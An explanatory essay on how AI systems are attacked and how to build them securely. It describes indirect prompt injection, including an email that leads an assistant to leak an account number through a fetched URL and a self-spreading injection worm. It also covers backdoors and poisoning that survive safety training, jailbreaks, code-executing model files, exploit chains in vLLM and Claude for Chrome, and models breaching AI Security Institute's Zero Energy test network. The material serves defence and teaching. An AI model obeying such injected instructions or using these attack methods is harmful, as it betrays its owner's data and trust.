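# How insecurely built AI systems are hacked and deceived, and what building them securely requires

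## How AI systems are built and where attackers get in

AI security is the part of computer security that deals with systems containing a model, which is a trained program that turns an input, such as text or an image, into an output. These systems filter spam, compare faces with identity documents, write software and answer people's mail. Attackers can break into the computers that run them, as with any other software, but the model gives them additional ways to attack. They can alter an input so that the model gives the wrong output, plant material in the data the model learns from, or write a sentence that the model treats as an instruction.

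Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) catalogues them for NIST, the US standards institute. It leaves out attacks on the underlying computers and networks, which older catalogues cover. Much of the disagreement in this field is about what share of the danger comes from those attacks.

### An email assistant, from training data to use

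A small software firm might sell an assistant to people who get too much email. The assistant can read its owner's incoming messages, look up the owner's bank account number in a private file, and fetch web pages. A spam filter screens messages before they reach the assistant. Developers routinely build modest products like this.

The system is built around a language model, a model that works on text, which the firm probably did not train. Different organisations now collect the data, train the models and build the applications, and a small number of general-purpose models support a great many products. The developer of a general-purpose model first gathers an enormous amount of text, much of it from public websites. The dataset is often just a list of links to other people's servers. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each round the training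 program adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, to improve its predictions. Further training on a much smaller set of example answers written by people turns the model into an assistant. The developer then has people compare answers, trains a scoring model on their preferences, and adjusts the assistant's weights again to raise its scores. The assistant also learns to refuse some requests at this stage.

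Training produces a large file of numbers called weights. Engineers can often audit open-source code for planted flaws, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to audit weights the same way.

The firm either downloads the weights or pays to send queries to the developer's servers. It writes a system prompt, a standing instruction in plain English that the model reads before everything else, and connects some tools, which are functions the model can call to do things like fetch a page or run code. The model only produces text. When that text has the form of a tool request, ordinary code written by the firm carries out the request and adds the result to what the model reads next. The model then produces more text, which may include another request that the code handles the same way.

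An agent is a language model connected to tools and allowed to take several steps on its own. The definition in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that people check on the agent much less often than it acts.

Suppose the owner asks whether the plumber's invoice matches the prices on the plumber's website. To answer, the agent finds the invoice in the mailbox and fetches the web page. The model then reads the firm's system prompt, the owner's question, the email and the web page as one run of text. The email and the page come from outside the firm and are untrusted content, which means anything the system reads that an attacker could have written. Syed and colleagues attribute the added risk of agents largely to this mixing of trusted and untrusted text, combined with the agent's access to tools. A person can usually check and correct a chatbot's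 false statement, but a tool call may have taken effect, perhaps irreversibly, before anyone checks it.

### Where each attack strikes

The NIST catalogue sorts attacks partly by whether the attacker wants to put the system out of action, make it produce wrong results, or get private information out of it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, divided security violations in much the same way, into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and denial of use. For systems that generate text or images, the catalogue adds misuse, where the attacker wants the system to work, but for a purpose its owner forbids.

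In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input, often slightly, so that the model misreads it. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and someone with access to the model's weights can compute one. In the running example, an attacker could use one to get a malicious message past the spam filter and through to the assistant. Researchers evaded Proofpoint's commercial email-protection product by training a copy of its model and studying the copy. Criminals seem to use simpler methods. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, investigators found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had used tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

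Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Sometimes it leaves a backdoor, hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. The assistant is exposed in two places. If its spam filter keeps learning from new mail, an attacker can send emails designed to mistrain it, as attackers tried to do to Gmail's filter with millions of emails. The language model was trained on web pages downloaded from a list of links, so somebody who buys a domain on that list can choose what the next download from it contains. The firm might also adopt a model that is already poisoned, and researchers have built backdoors that survive both later fine-tuning by a customer and additional safety training.

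Extraction attacks take private data, or the model itself, out of the system. Language models memorise some of their training text, so if the firm had trained its model further on customers' mail, a stranger might recover pieces of that mail by querying the model. Attackers can also extract text from the model's current input, including hidden prompts. In one set of experiments, a few fixed queries recovered more than 60 per cent of the hidden prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. Attackers who target the model itself try to reconstruct its weights or build a working equivalent, usually to prepare for another attack.

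Prompt injection puts instructions in a language model's input so that the model follows them against its owner's wishes. It is indirect when the instructions arrive in untrusted content, such as an email. An assistant that can read email, look up account details and fetch web pages is vulnerable to this. A stranger's email could tell the model to look up the owner's account number and then fetch a page whose address contains it. The request sends the full address, including the account number, to whoever runs the server, and the owner doesn't have to click anything. The attack works because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of leak with files that users had uploaded. They have also described how an assistant that can send email could be made to forward the malicious message to every contact, spreading the injection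 as a worm.

Misuse covers cases where the user is the attacker. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A subscriber might use one to have the assistant draft convincing fraudulent letters, which harm the people who receive them even though the account number stays safe and the subscriber is satisfied.

AI systems still have the older weaknesses of software. Vassilev and colleagues observe that they inherit software's dependence on third-party components. The assistant has a login page, a mail connector, a page fetcher and many libraries written by others, and an attacker who finds a vulnerability in any of them may not need to attack the model.

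### What the attacker knows, and how many tries they get

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, a claim that a system is secure is hard to interpret.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and structure. In a black-box attack, they can only send queries and see the outputs. In a grey-box attack, they have partial knowledge, such as the model's structure but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, since they require only the interface that ordinary users have. Even with only query access, recent methods can find an adversarial example for an image classifier in fewer than 1,000 queries. Attacks also tend to transfer between models, so an attacker can develop one on a model with public weights and then try it on a closed one. Testing against white-box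 attacks is still useful because it shows how a defence does in the worst case, against an adaptive attacker who knows the defence and designs attacks against it.

The stranger who emails the assistant is hard to place on this scale. They may be unable even to send the system a query, and may control only something it will read. But they could also buy a subscription and practise on their own mailbox.

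The number of tries an attacker gets matters as much as what the attacker knows. Saltzer and Schroeder's example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a machine making a million guesses a second can try them all in under half a second. They warned that many protections can't be measured this way, because the attacker defeats them by finding a mistake, and nobody can say how long that will take.

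The usual measure of attacks on models is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. It should be reported with the number of attempts allowed. If each malicious email independently has a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of *n* emails works is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63 per cent for a hundred emails and 95 per cent for three hundred. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than this, while a defender who notices the first fifty emails could block the rest.

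### Three meanings of "built incorrectly"

If the account number leaks, people will say that the firm built its assistant incorrectly, which could mean any of three things. A fair amount of the argument in this field is between people who mean different things by it.

They might mean that the firm left the server with the private files open to anyone who knew its address. That mistake is in the code or its configuration and doesn't involve the model. An engineer can fix it and test the fix.

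They might mean that the code did exactly what the firm intended and the model followed a stranger's instructions. The weakness is in the learned model, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can train the model further, which may make the failure rarer, but it is hard to promise by how much. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning methods lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on, so developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may undo them.

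Or they might assume that the model will sometimes fail, and ask why software that reads mail from strangers could also see the account number and contact any server on the internet. They would then blame a design that gives a fallible model too much authority. This particular theft would have failed if the firm had withheld either the account number or unrestricted internet access during that session, even with the same code quality and the same model weights.

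One incident can involve all of these. An attacker might find the system prompt on an open server, use it to write a better injection, and succeed because of what the agent has permission to do. But each problem needs a different repair, and different people would have to make it.

### What computer security had already worked out

Much of the vocabulary for the design fault is about fifty years old. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a specialist panel's conclusion that existing systems were hopeless for this purpose and that there was little chance of making them secure afterwards, because security had to be in the design from the start. Designing a system this way, with the maker responsible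 for its security, is now called secure by design. The panel also had limited faith in "tiger teams", which tested systems by trying to break in. No known team had yet failed, but Anderson wrote that if one did, the only conclusion would be that the system's security was unknown.

The panel's main proposal was the reference monitor, a small trusted program that checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect. In Anderson's version, hardware could do part of this work. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, the system had to invoke it every time, and it had to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson cited one operating system of the day, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, as far too big to qualify.

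A language model would make a worse reference monitor, because it has billions of weights and a paragraph of hostile text can change what it does. Asking the assistant's own model whether a tool call is safe therefore does not provide a reference monitor. A short program between the model and the page fetcher that allows requests only to addresses on a list comes much closer.

Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), they were expanding a list of five that Saltzer had drawn from work on Multics, an early system for sharing a computer among many users. The best known is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task needs. They argued for it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so it helps even when nobody can predict what the error will be. In the assistant,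 least privilege would keep the account number from the part that summarises mail, which doesn't need it.

Two of the other principles apply directly to agents. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults deny all access except what is explicitly permitted. If the firm leaves a legitimate website off a list of permitted addresses, the owner complains and the firm adds it. But if the firm relies on a list of forbidden addresses and omits a malicious one, it may not notice the mistake until the money is gone.

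The term "confused deputy" comes from a story in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

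Hardy could not find a line of code at fault. The part that wrote debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler its licence. The compiler then had authority from both the company and the user, and no way to keep the two apart. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate powers that is tricked into using them by someone who lacks them. Hardy's solution was to have the user hand over an unforgeable token that both identified the output file and carried the right to write to it. A user without a token for the billing file could not damage it.

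The email assistant is a deputy of this sort. Its power to open the private file comes from the owner, but the request to open it may come from a stranger. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". SQL injection is an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command. Vassilev and colleagues see a similar flaw behind both attacks, whereas the NCSC thinks developers should stop treating prompt injection as a form of code injection. The NCSC's view seems more useful to a designer. Hardy could make the compiler specify whose authority it was using for each file, but nobody can yet get a language model to do this reliably, because the owner's words and the stranger's words reach it as one text.

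### Four views of the main fault

There are four main views of why an attack like the one on the account number succeeds. Some people think AI security is mostly ordinary software security, and that attackers get in through careless code, loose configuration and bad components. Others blame the model and expect training to make successful deception rare. A third group expects deception to continue whatever the training, and blames systems that trust the model with too much. The fourth view is that some tasks should not go to AI at all, at least for now. The NCSC leaves room for this view. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC post's author, who allowed that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.

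Few people hold only one of these views, and the disagreements are mostly about questions that evidence can help answer. One is how many real breaches began with a deceived model, and how many with an exposed server or a stolen password. Another is whether training holds up against an adaptive attacker who makes hundreds of attempts, or only against the attacks its designers had in mind. A third is how useful the assistant remains if it can't read strangers' mail, see the account number and contact any server all in the same session. The fourth view depends most on how bad the worst outcome would be and whether anyone could reverse it. A failure rate that an owner might accept in a program that sorts mail could rule out the same model for a hospital or a power grid.

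## The view that AI security is mostly ordinary software security

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American companies and public bodies, states this view plainly. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, two of its staff, Lai and Spring, describe AI as software that does "fancy data processing". AI makers therefore have the same duties to customers as other software makers. They should treat customers' security as a core business requirement from the first idea until the product is retired, and the product should be secure out of the box, with little extra setup or cost.

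Lai and Spring also argue that weaknesses peculiar to AI matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure. Someone who alters a picture so that a model misreads it wants to change the model's output. Breaking into the server that runs the model achieves the same thing, and attackers have well-practised ways of doing that when the server runs software with known flaws. Similarly, if the email assistant's private files are on an open server, an attacker can get the account number without writing an email to trick the assistant.

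This view seems right about attackers who can reach the server. It is less convincing about a stranger who can only send email, because writing a few sentences may be easier than finding a flaw in a well-maintained login page. The argument helps a firm decide what to fix first, but it doesn't show that the remaining problems are small.

Lai and Spring accept that existing software security practices won't solve some problems, such as altered inputs that make a car misbehave on the road or hide an object from security-camera software. They see these as conceptually similar to "improper input validation", a long-standing problem in which a program accepts input it should have rejected, but different in practice. A programmer can write a rule that rejects a date whose month is 13, but nobody knows how to write one that reliably tells an altered photograph of a stop sign from an unaltered one.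 Still, Lai and Spring want AI engineers to start with the existing practices, which they think the field has too often put off.

### Model files that run code

Many model files contain instructions as well as numbers. PyTorch, one of the most popular libraries for building models, originally saved them with pickle, a general-purpose Python format for storing objects from a running program. Numbers alone can't describe an arbitrary object, so a pickle file contains a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Some of these instructions make Python call a named function. Whoever writes the file can name a function that runs commands on the computer, and Python will call it when a firm that has downloaded the model loads it, before anyone has asked the model a question.

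Scanning the files first has not worked very well. The tool Picklescan checks pickle files for suspicious imports and function calls, but researchers at the security company JFrog found ways to make it report malicious files as safe, according to The Hacker News. Such scanners have the same problem as a list of forbidden web addresses, because their developers have to think of every dangerous function in advance.

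To make loading safer, PyTorch's developers added an option called `weights_only`, which restricts what a file can do during loading, and their documentation recommended it as safe. Zhou and Song (2025), security engineers at Alibaba Cloud, explain in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* why it wasn't. Even with the option on, the loading function still accepted files in another PyTorch format, TorchScript, which stores program code next to the model's numbers. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-TCHST-301* advises people to treat a TorchScript file as an executable package. Zhou and Song found several vulnerabilities in the part of PyTorch that handles these files and used them to run their own code on the machine that loaded the file.

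The flaw violated Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which requires a check on every access. The developers had restricted pickle but left attackers another way in. GitHub's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) rates the flaw, CVE-2025-32434, as critical. It affected versions up to 2.5.1 and put even users who had followed the documentation at risk. PyTorch fixed it in 2.6.0.

Zhou found another fault in the same option. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* explains that the restricted loader did not check some pickle instructions or confirm that the stored data's stated size matched its real size, so a crafted file could corrupt the computer's memory. The option also protects only people who turn it on. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-31214* describes a script in a public collection of machine-learning tools that loaded model files without it.

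A more thorough fix is to use a format that can't hold code, such as SafeTensors. According to Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, SafeTensors joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026 and is now the officially recommended format for distributing models. Canonical also recommends that publishers sign their models cryptographically, so that a user's software can detect tampering before it loads the file. A signature shows who published the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the publisher was honest or that the weights are free of a backdoor.

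### Taking over the server that runs the model

vLLM is an open-source program that runs language models on a server and answers requests. Until early 2026 some vLLM servers had a flaw, CVE-2026-22778, through which an outsider could take over the whole machine by sending it a link to a video. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes how an attacker could do this by combining two faults.

One flaw was in the software that decodes JPEG 2000 images, which a video can contain. The decoder sets aside a block of memory for each picture. A malformed picture could make the decoder write past the end of that block, over other data, including data that controls what the program does next. An attacker who carefully chose the bytes written there could make the server run commands.

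Operating systems make this difficult by placing code and data at random memory addresses, so the attacker doesn't know where to aim. The other fault undid most of that protection, because vLLM responded to invalid images with an error message that contained a memory address. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, this cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight.

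A default installation of vLLM had no authentication, so anyone who could reach the server could try this attack. Requiring an API key, a secret that customers send with each request, didn't stop it, because one route into the server processed the request before checking the key. Only servers running a video model were vulnerable. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* scores the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and traces the memory error to a known vulnerability in the decoder, which vLLM's developers had not written.

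The attacker takes over the server while it is still decoding the video, before the model receives it, so more training would not have prevented the attack. The attacker could then read customers' queries, change the answers or copy the weights.

vLLM had another flaw that could defeat a firm's move to a safer file format. A downloaded model often comes with some Python code, and vLLM has a setting with which the operator agrees to run it. GitLab reports that vLLM loaded some of this code at startup without consulting the setting. A firm could have chosen weights in SafeTensors, refused to trust the accompanying code, and run an attacker's program anyway.

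### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension, a small program added to the browser, that lets Anthropic's model Claude read pages and act for the user. In July 2026 the security firm Manifold Security showed that another extension could start Claude for Chrome's built-in tasks. There are nine of these tasks, some of which read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or calendar, and Claude for Chrome starts one when it detects a click on the claude.ai website. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that it never checked whether the user had made the click.

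Browsers already mark a click from a person's mouse as trusted and a click generated by a script as untrusted, IT-Branschen explains, but Claude for Chrome didn't check the mark. Another extension with permission to run scripts on claude.ai could forge a click to make Claude start the task with the user's access to the mailbox. Claude for Chrome was therefore a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

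After researchers reported an earlier, related flaw called ClaudeBleed, Anthropic stopped other extensions from sending Claude arbitrary instructions and limited them to the fixed tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that this limited what could be requested, but not who could make the requests. Manifold reported the remaining gap on 21 May, according to TechRadar, and found the code unchanged eight updates later, in the version released on 7 July.

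The harm depends partly on a setting. The Hacker News (2026) notes that by default the user has to approve the forged task before it runs. If the user has switched on "Act without asking", Claude reads the material silently, and Manifold raises its rating of the flaw from high to critical. The missing check was an ordinary bug, but offering a mode in which an assistant reads someone's mail without asking is a decision about how much authority to give it. People who blame systems for trusting the model too much could fairly say that this part of the case supports their view.

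### Stealing a model, and copying one

A model's weights are stored in files, which a thief can take like any others, with a stolen password or through a flaw like the ones in vLLM. The thief then has the model without having paid to train it, and can use white-box access to design attacks or train the model further to remove its refusals.

Ordinary security has good defenses against this kind of theft. A developer can limit who has access to the file, encrypt it in storage and log every attempt to read it. The file's size also helps. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in about 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the operator caps the server's outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, the theft takes about 13 days, and the server can still send about 125,000 characters of answers every second. Lai and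 Spring add that attackers can sometimes recover training data from a model, so on their reasoning a firm should restrict access to the model as tightly as access to that data.

None of this stops a paying customer from copying a model through its own answers. The simplest case is a spam filter that turns each email into *d* numbers, *x*, and returns a probability *p* that the email is spam. If the filter is a logistic regression, a very common type of model, then

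ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*,

where *w* is the list of *d* weights and *b* is one more number learned in training. The customer knows *x* and *p*, so every query gives a linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns. With 1,000 inputs, 1,001 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for the entire model. The operator can make this harder by rounding the probability or returning only "spam" or "not spam", but the customer can respond by sending more queries.

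Nobody can solve for all the weights of a large language model this way. Someone who wants a copy can instead send the model many questions, collect the answers and train another model to imitate them, which researchers call distillation. The copy will have different weights, but it may behave much like the original on the subjects those questions covered. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a post from 30 September 2026 on disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

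Access control does little to prevent copying because the customer has permission to make every query. The provider can limit how fast each account sends queries and look for groups of accounts that seem to be working together, but the copier can open more accounts and slow down. Banks similarly manage fraud without eliminating it. Of the attacks in this section, copying fits the ordinary-software view least well, because the copier needs the same answers that the provider sells.

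### What better engineering would fix

Lai and Spring recommend memory-safe languages for software that processes model files. In these languages a program checks that each write stays inside its block of memory, so an error like the one in the JPEG 2000 decoder would probably crash the program instead of giving an attacker control of it. They also want AI developers to keep software bills of materials, which list every component in a product, including models and their data. A firm that installed vLLM might not have known that it was also running a vulnerable video decoder. An inventory would have listed the decoder, and the firm could have used public identifiers such as CVE numbers to match the list against known flaws automatically. Authentication would have kept most strangers out of vLLM if it came before any processing.

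These remedies would not have caught every flaw. Browser extensions are written in JavaScript, which is already memory-safe, and the forged click still worked. PyTorch's loader accepted TorchScript files because nobody had applied the restriction to them. In both cases the programmers had missed a requirement, and using a safer language doesn't prevent that.

Formal verification gives much stronger assurance than testing. A programmer states a property precisely, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program has it. The proof covers every input within its stated limits, not just the inputs somebody thought to try. Verification has traditionally been very slow. For example, seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years to verify.

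Suppose someone proved that the JPEG 2000 decoder never writes outside its block of memory on any picture up to a set size. For those pictures, the proof would have ruled out the memory error behind the vLLM attack. It would not cover larger pictures or errors unrelated to memory, and a memory-safe program can still send a file to the wrong person.

Programmers also have to think of a property before they can prove it. Anthropic could in principle have proved that only a genuine click starts a task in Claude for Chrome, but a programmer who had thought to specify that would probably have added the check. For the email assistant, the property would be something like "the model acts only on its owner's instructions". Nobody can yet prove this because nobody has defined it precisely for a program made of billions of weights. Verified libraries would make the mail connector and the page fetcher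 safer, but they wouldn't change how the model processes the stranger's email.

### Zero Energy

Firms have usually been able to rely on skilled attackers being scarce and expensive. A well-run network didn't have to be flawless if an expert needed several weeks to break into it. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a result that makes that scarcity and expense harder to rely on.

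AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The designers modelled the likely threats, and experts reviewed the security design. AISI's earlier tests had included a deliberate weakness for the model to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that AISI wanted to know whether a model could find its own way through a network like Zero Energy, where nobody had planted one.

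The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the NCSC helped review its architecture. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the layout. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research and manages its corporate, administrative and research computers as three separate groups, each with its own accounts. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for privileged work. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and its computers run software that detects attacks.

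Each model started on a machine that was connected to the network but not to the internet, and it had no login for the network. Its goal was to recover a scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the Windows computers in that part of the company. AISI gave it no other information.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in all twelve only about one time in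 twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

Besides trying known techniques, the two successful models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance in public use, where the safeguards are on. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, which means it doesn't refuse about one in twelve. The result is therefore better evidence of what an attacker could do with an equally capable model without safeguards than of what an ordinary subscriber could do.

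A mistake in the router's configuration also made the network easier to attack than AISI had intended, because it let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected machines directly. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares this to starting with a foothold inside the network. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly on simulated machines, and the software lacked recent patches. No security team was watching, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice for 15 hours. Even so, AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might get further with a larger budget or a human guide.

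### The reply

Someone who holds the ordinary-software view can answer that the AI models in this test broke into a conventional software system, not another AI system, which makes conventional flaws more urgent. Good practice is also meant to prevent a misconfigured router, outdated patches and the lack of a security team.

Other evidence supports this answer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means such as exposed credentials. In November the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and said that none of the weaknesses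 involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Martin adds that attackers' use of AI leaves less margin for organisations that neglect the basics.

The router is an awkward example for this reply, however, because the finished network contained a serious mistake even though specialists designed Zero Energy and other specialists reviewed the design. A firm with a smaller budget and twenty years of old equipment will probably make more such mistakes. The NCSC's statement that the weaknesses were not new also came a week before AISI described models doing original research on hardened services. The NCSC then called that result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised IT teams to expose less to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Those measures are familiar, but few organisations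 have ever patched that quickly.

Defenders can use the same models, and AI is already helping them find and fix flaws faster. The NCSC's chief executive said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, still expects attackers to benefit more for now, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely. If he is wrong and defenders catch up, the ordinary-software view will look much stronger for networks like Zero Energy. Its proponents would still need a way to protect the email assistant, whose model can follow a stranger's instructions even when its code has no bugs.

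## The view that models can be trained to resist deception

People who blame the model argue that the email assistant follows a stranger's instructions because of what its weights compute, so better training should make it stop. If that works, a company that makes its model harder to fool improves every product built on that model, including the carelessly designed ones. The assistant can also keep the access to the mailbox, the account number and the web that its owner wanted it to have.

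Researchers have been trying to train image classifiers to resist deception for more than a decade. Their results are a useful guide because an attack on an image, unlike one in an email, has an exact mathematical description.

### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a program decides whether a small grey photograph shows a stop sign. The photograph is a list of 10,000 brightness values, *x*, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results:

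*s* = *w*·*x* + *b*.

A positive score means a stop sign. Now let an attacker change each value by at most *e*. To lower the score, the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the pixels with negative ones. Every change then pushes the same way, and the score moves by

*e* × Σ|*w*ᵢ|.

If the average absolute weight is 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 100, and with *e* = 0.01 the score moves by 1.0. A sign that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2 and the classifier misses it, although no pixel has changed by more than one per cent of the range from black to white.

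Random noise of the same size barely moves the score, because most of the changes cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01, random changes of plus or minus 0.01 typically move the score by about 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth as much as an attacker's chosen changes would. A classifier can therefore do well on grainy photographs and still be easy to attack.

A neural network isn't linear, but over a small enough region it behaves almost as if it were. In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this to attack networks in a single step. Training already uses a gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient for the input values instead:

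*x*′ = *x* + *e* × sign(∇ₓ*L*).

Here *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and each pixel's value changes by *e* in whichever direction raises the loss. In their best-known example, changing each value by 0.007 made a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Attackers usually do better by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one.

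In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues showed that such an attack could work on a real object filmed by a moving camera. They computed an alteration to a stop sign that worked in many photographs taken from different distances and angles, and confined it to a few black and white stickers. Their classifier classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames filmed from a moving car. The stickers were visible but looked like ordinary vandalism. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves and knew its weights, so the experiment didn't show that the stickers would have fooled the cars then on the road.

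### Training against the worst case

The obvious response is to show the model altered pictures, correctly labelled, while it is learning. Madry and colleagues gave this method, adversarial training, its standard form in 2018:

min over *w* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ *e* of *L*(*w*, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

The maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted change δ that most raises the loss on a picture *x* with the correct label *y*. The minimum represents the defender, who looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, the training program takes a batch of pictures, uses perhaps seven gradient steps to find a damaging change to each, and adjusts the weights to classify the altered pictures correctly. This takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Seven steps may miss the worst change, so a model can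 learn to resist the training program's attacks and still fail against a better attacker, as many published defences have.

A common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value in a picture by up to 8 of 255 levels, or about 3 per cent. Madry and colleagues' network correctly classified 87 per cent of the unaltered pictures and about 46 per cent of the attacked ones. By 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues had raised these figures to about 94 and 74 per cent, using far more computation and many synthetic training pictures. They projected that with further scaling, accuracy on attacked pictures would level off near 90 per cent, partly because some changes of that size make pictures hard for people to classify too.

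That is real progress, but a leading model still misread about a quarter of the attacked pictures in a test with only ten possible answers. In 2025 Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr described progress as slow even on such "toy" problems, and argued that the equivalent problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Developers of large models now often test something else. For the image tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, OpenAI combined text and pictures into forbidden requests and measured whether the model responded safely. Those tests are closer to jailbreaks than to computed changes in pixels.

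Some defences offer certified robustness, a proven guarantee that no change up to a stated size will alter the model's answer for a particular input. The proof is simple for the linear classifier. An attacker limited to *e* = 0.01 can move the score by at most 1.0, so a sign that scores 1.5 is safe from every such attack, including any not yet invented.

Neural networks need a less direct method. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put on a firm footing in 2019, the program adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer gets at least a share *p* of the votes, no change smaller than

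*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is about 0.64. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of that size, spread evenly, alters each value by less than half of one brightness level. A sticker that covers one per cent of the picture and changes each value there by 0.5 has a size of about 19, thirty times too large for the guarantee to cover. The proof also says nothing about whether the original answer was right.

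In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still counted adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the main defences that had held up against altered inputs. All three depend on a limit to what the attacker can change. A stranger who emails the assistant has no such limit. They write the malicious email from scratch, and it may be perfectly normal English.

### Teaching a model whose instructions count

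Developers therefore try to train language models to prioritize instructions by their source. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank the application developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in untrusted content. The software around the model marks the source of each part of the text. Training presents the model with many examples in which these parts conflict and rewards it for following the higher-ranking one.

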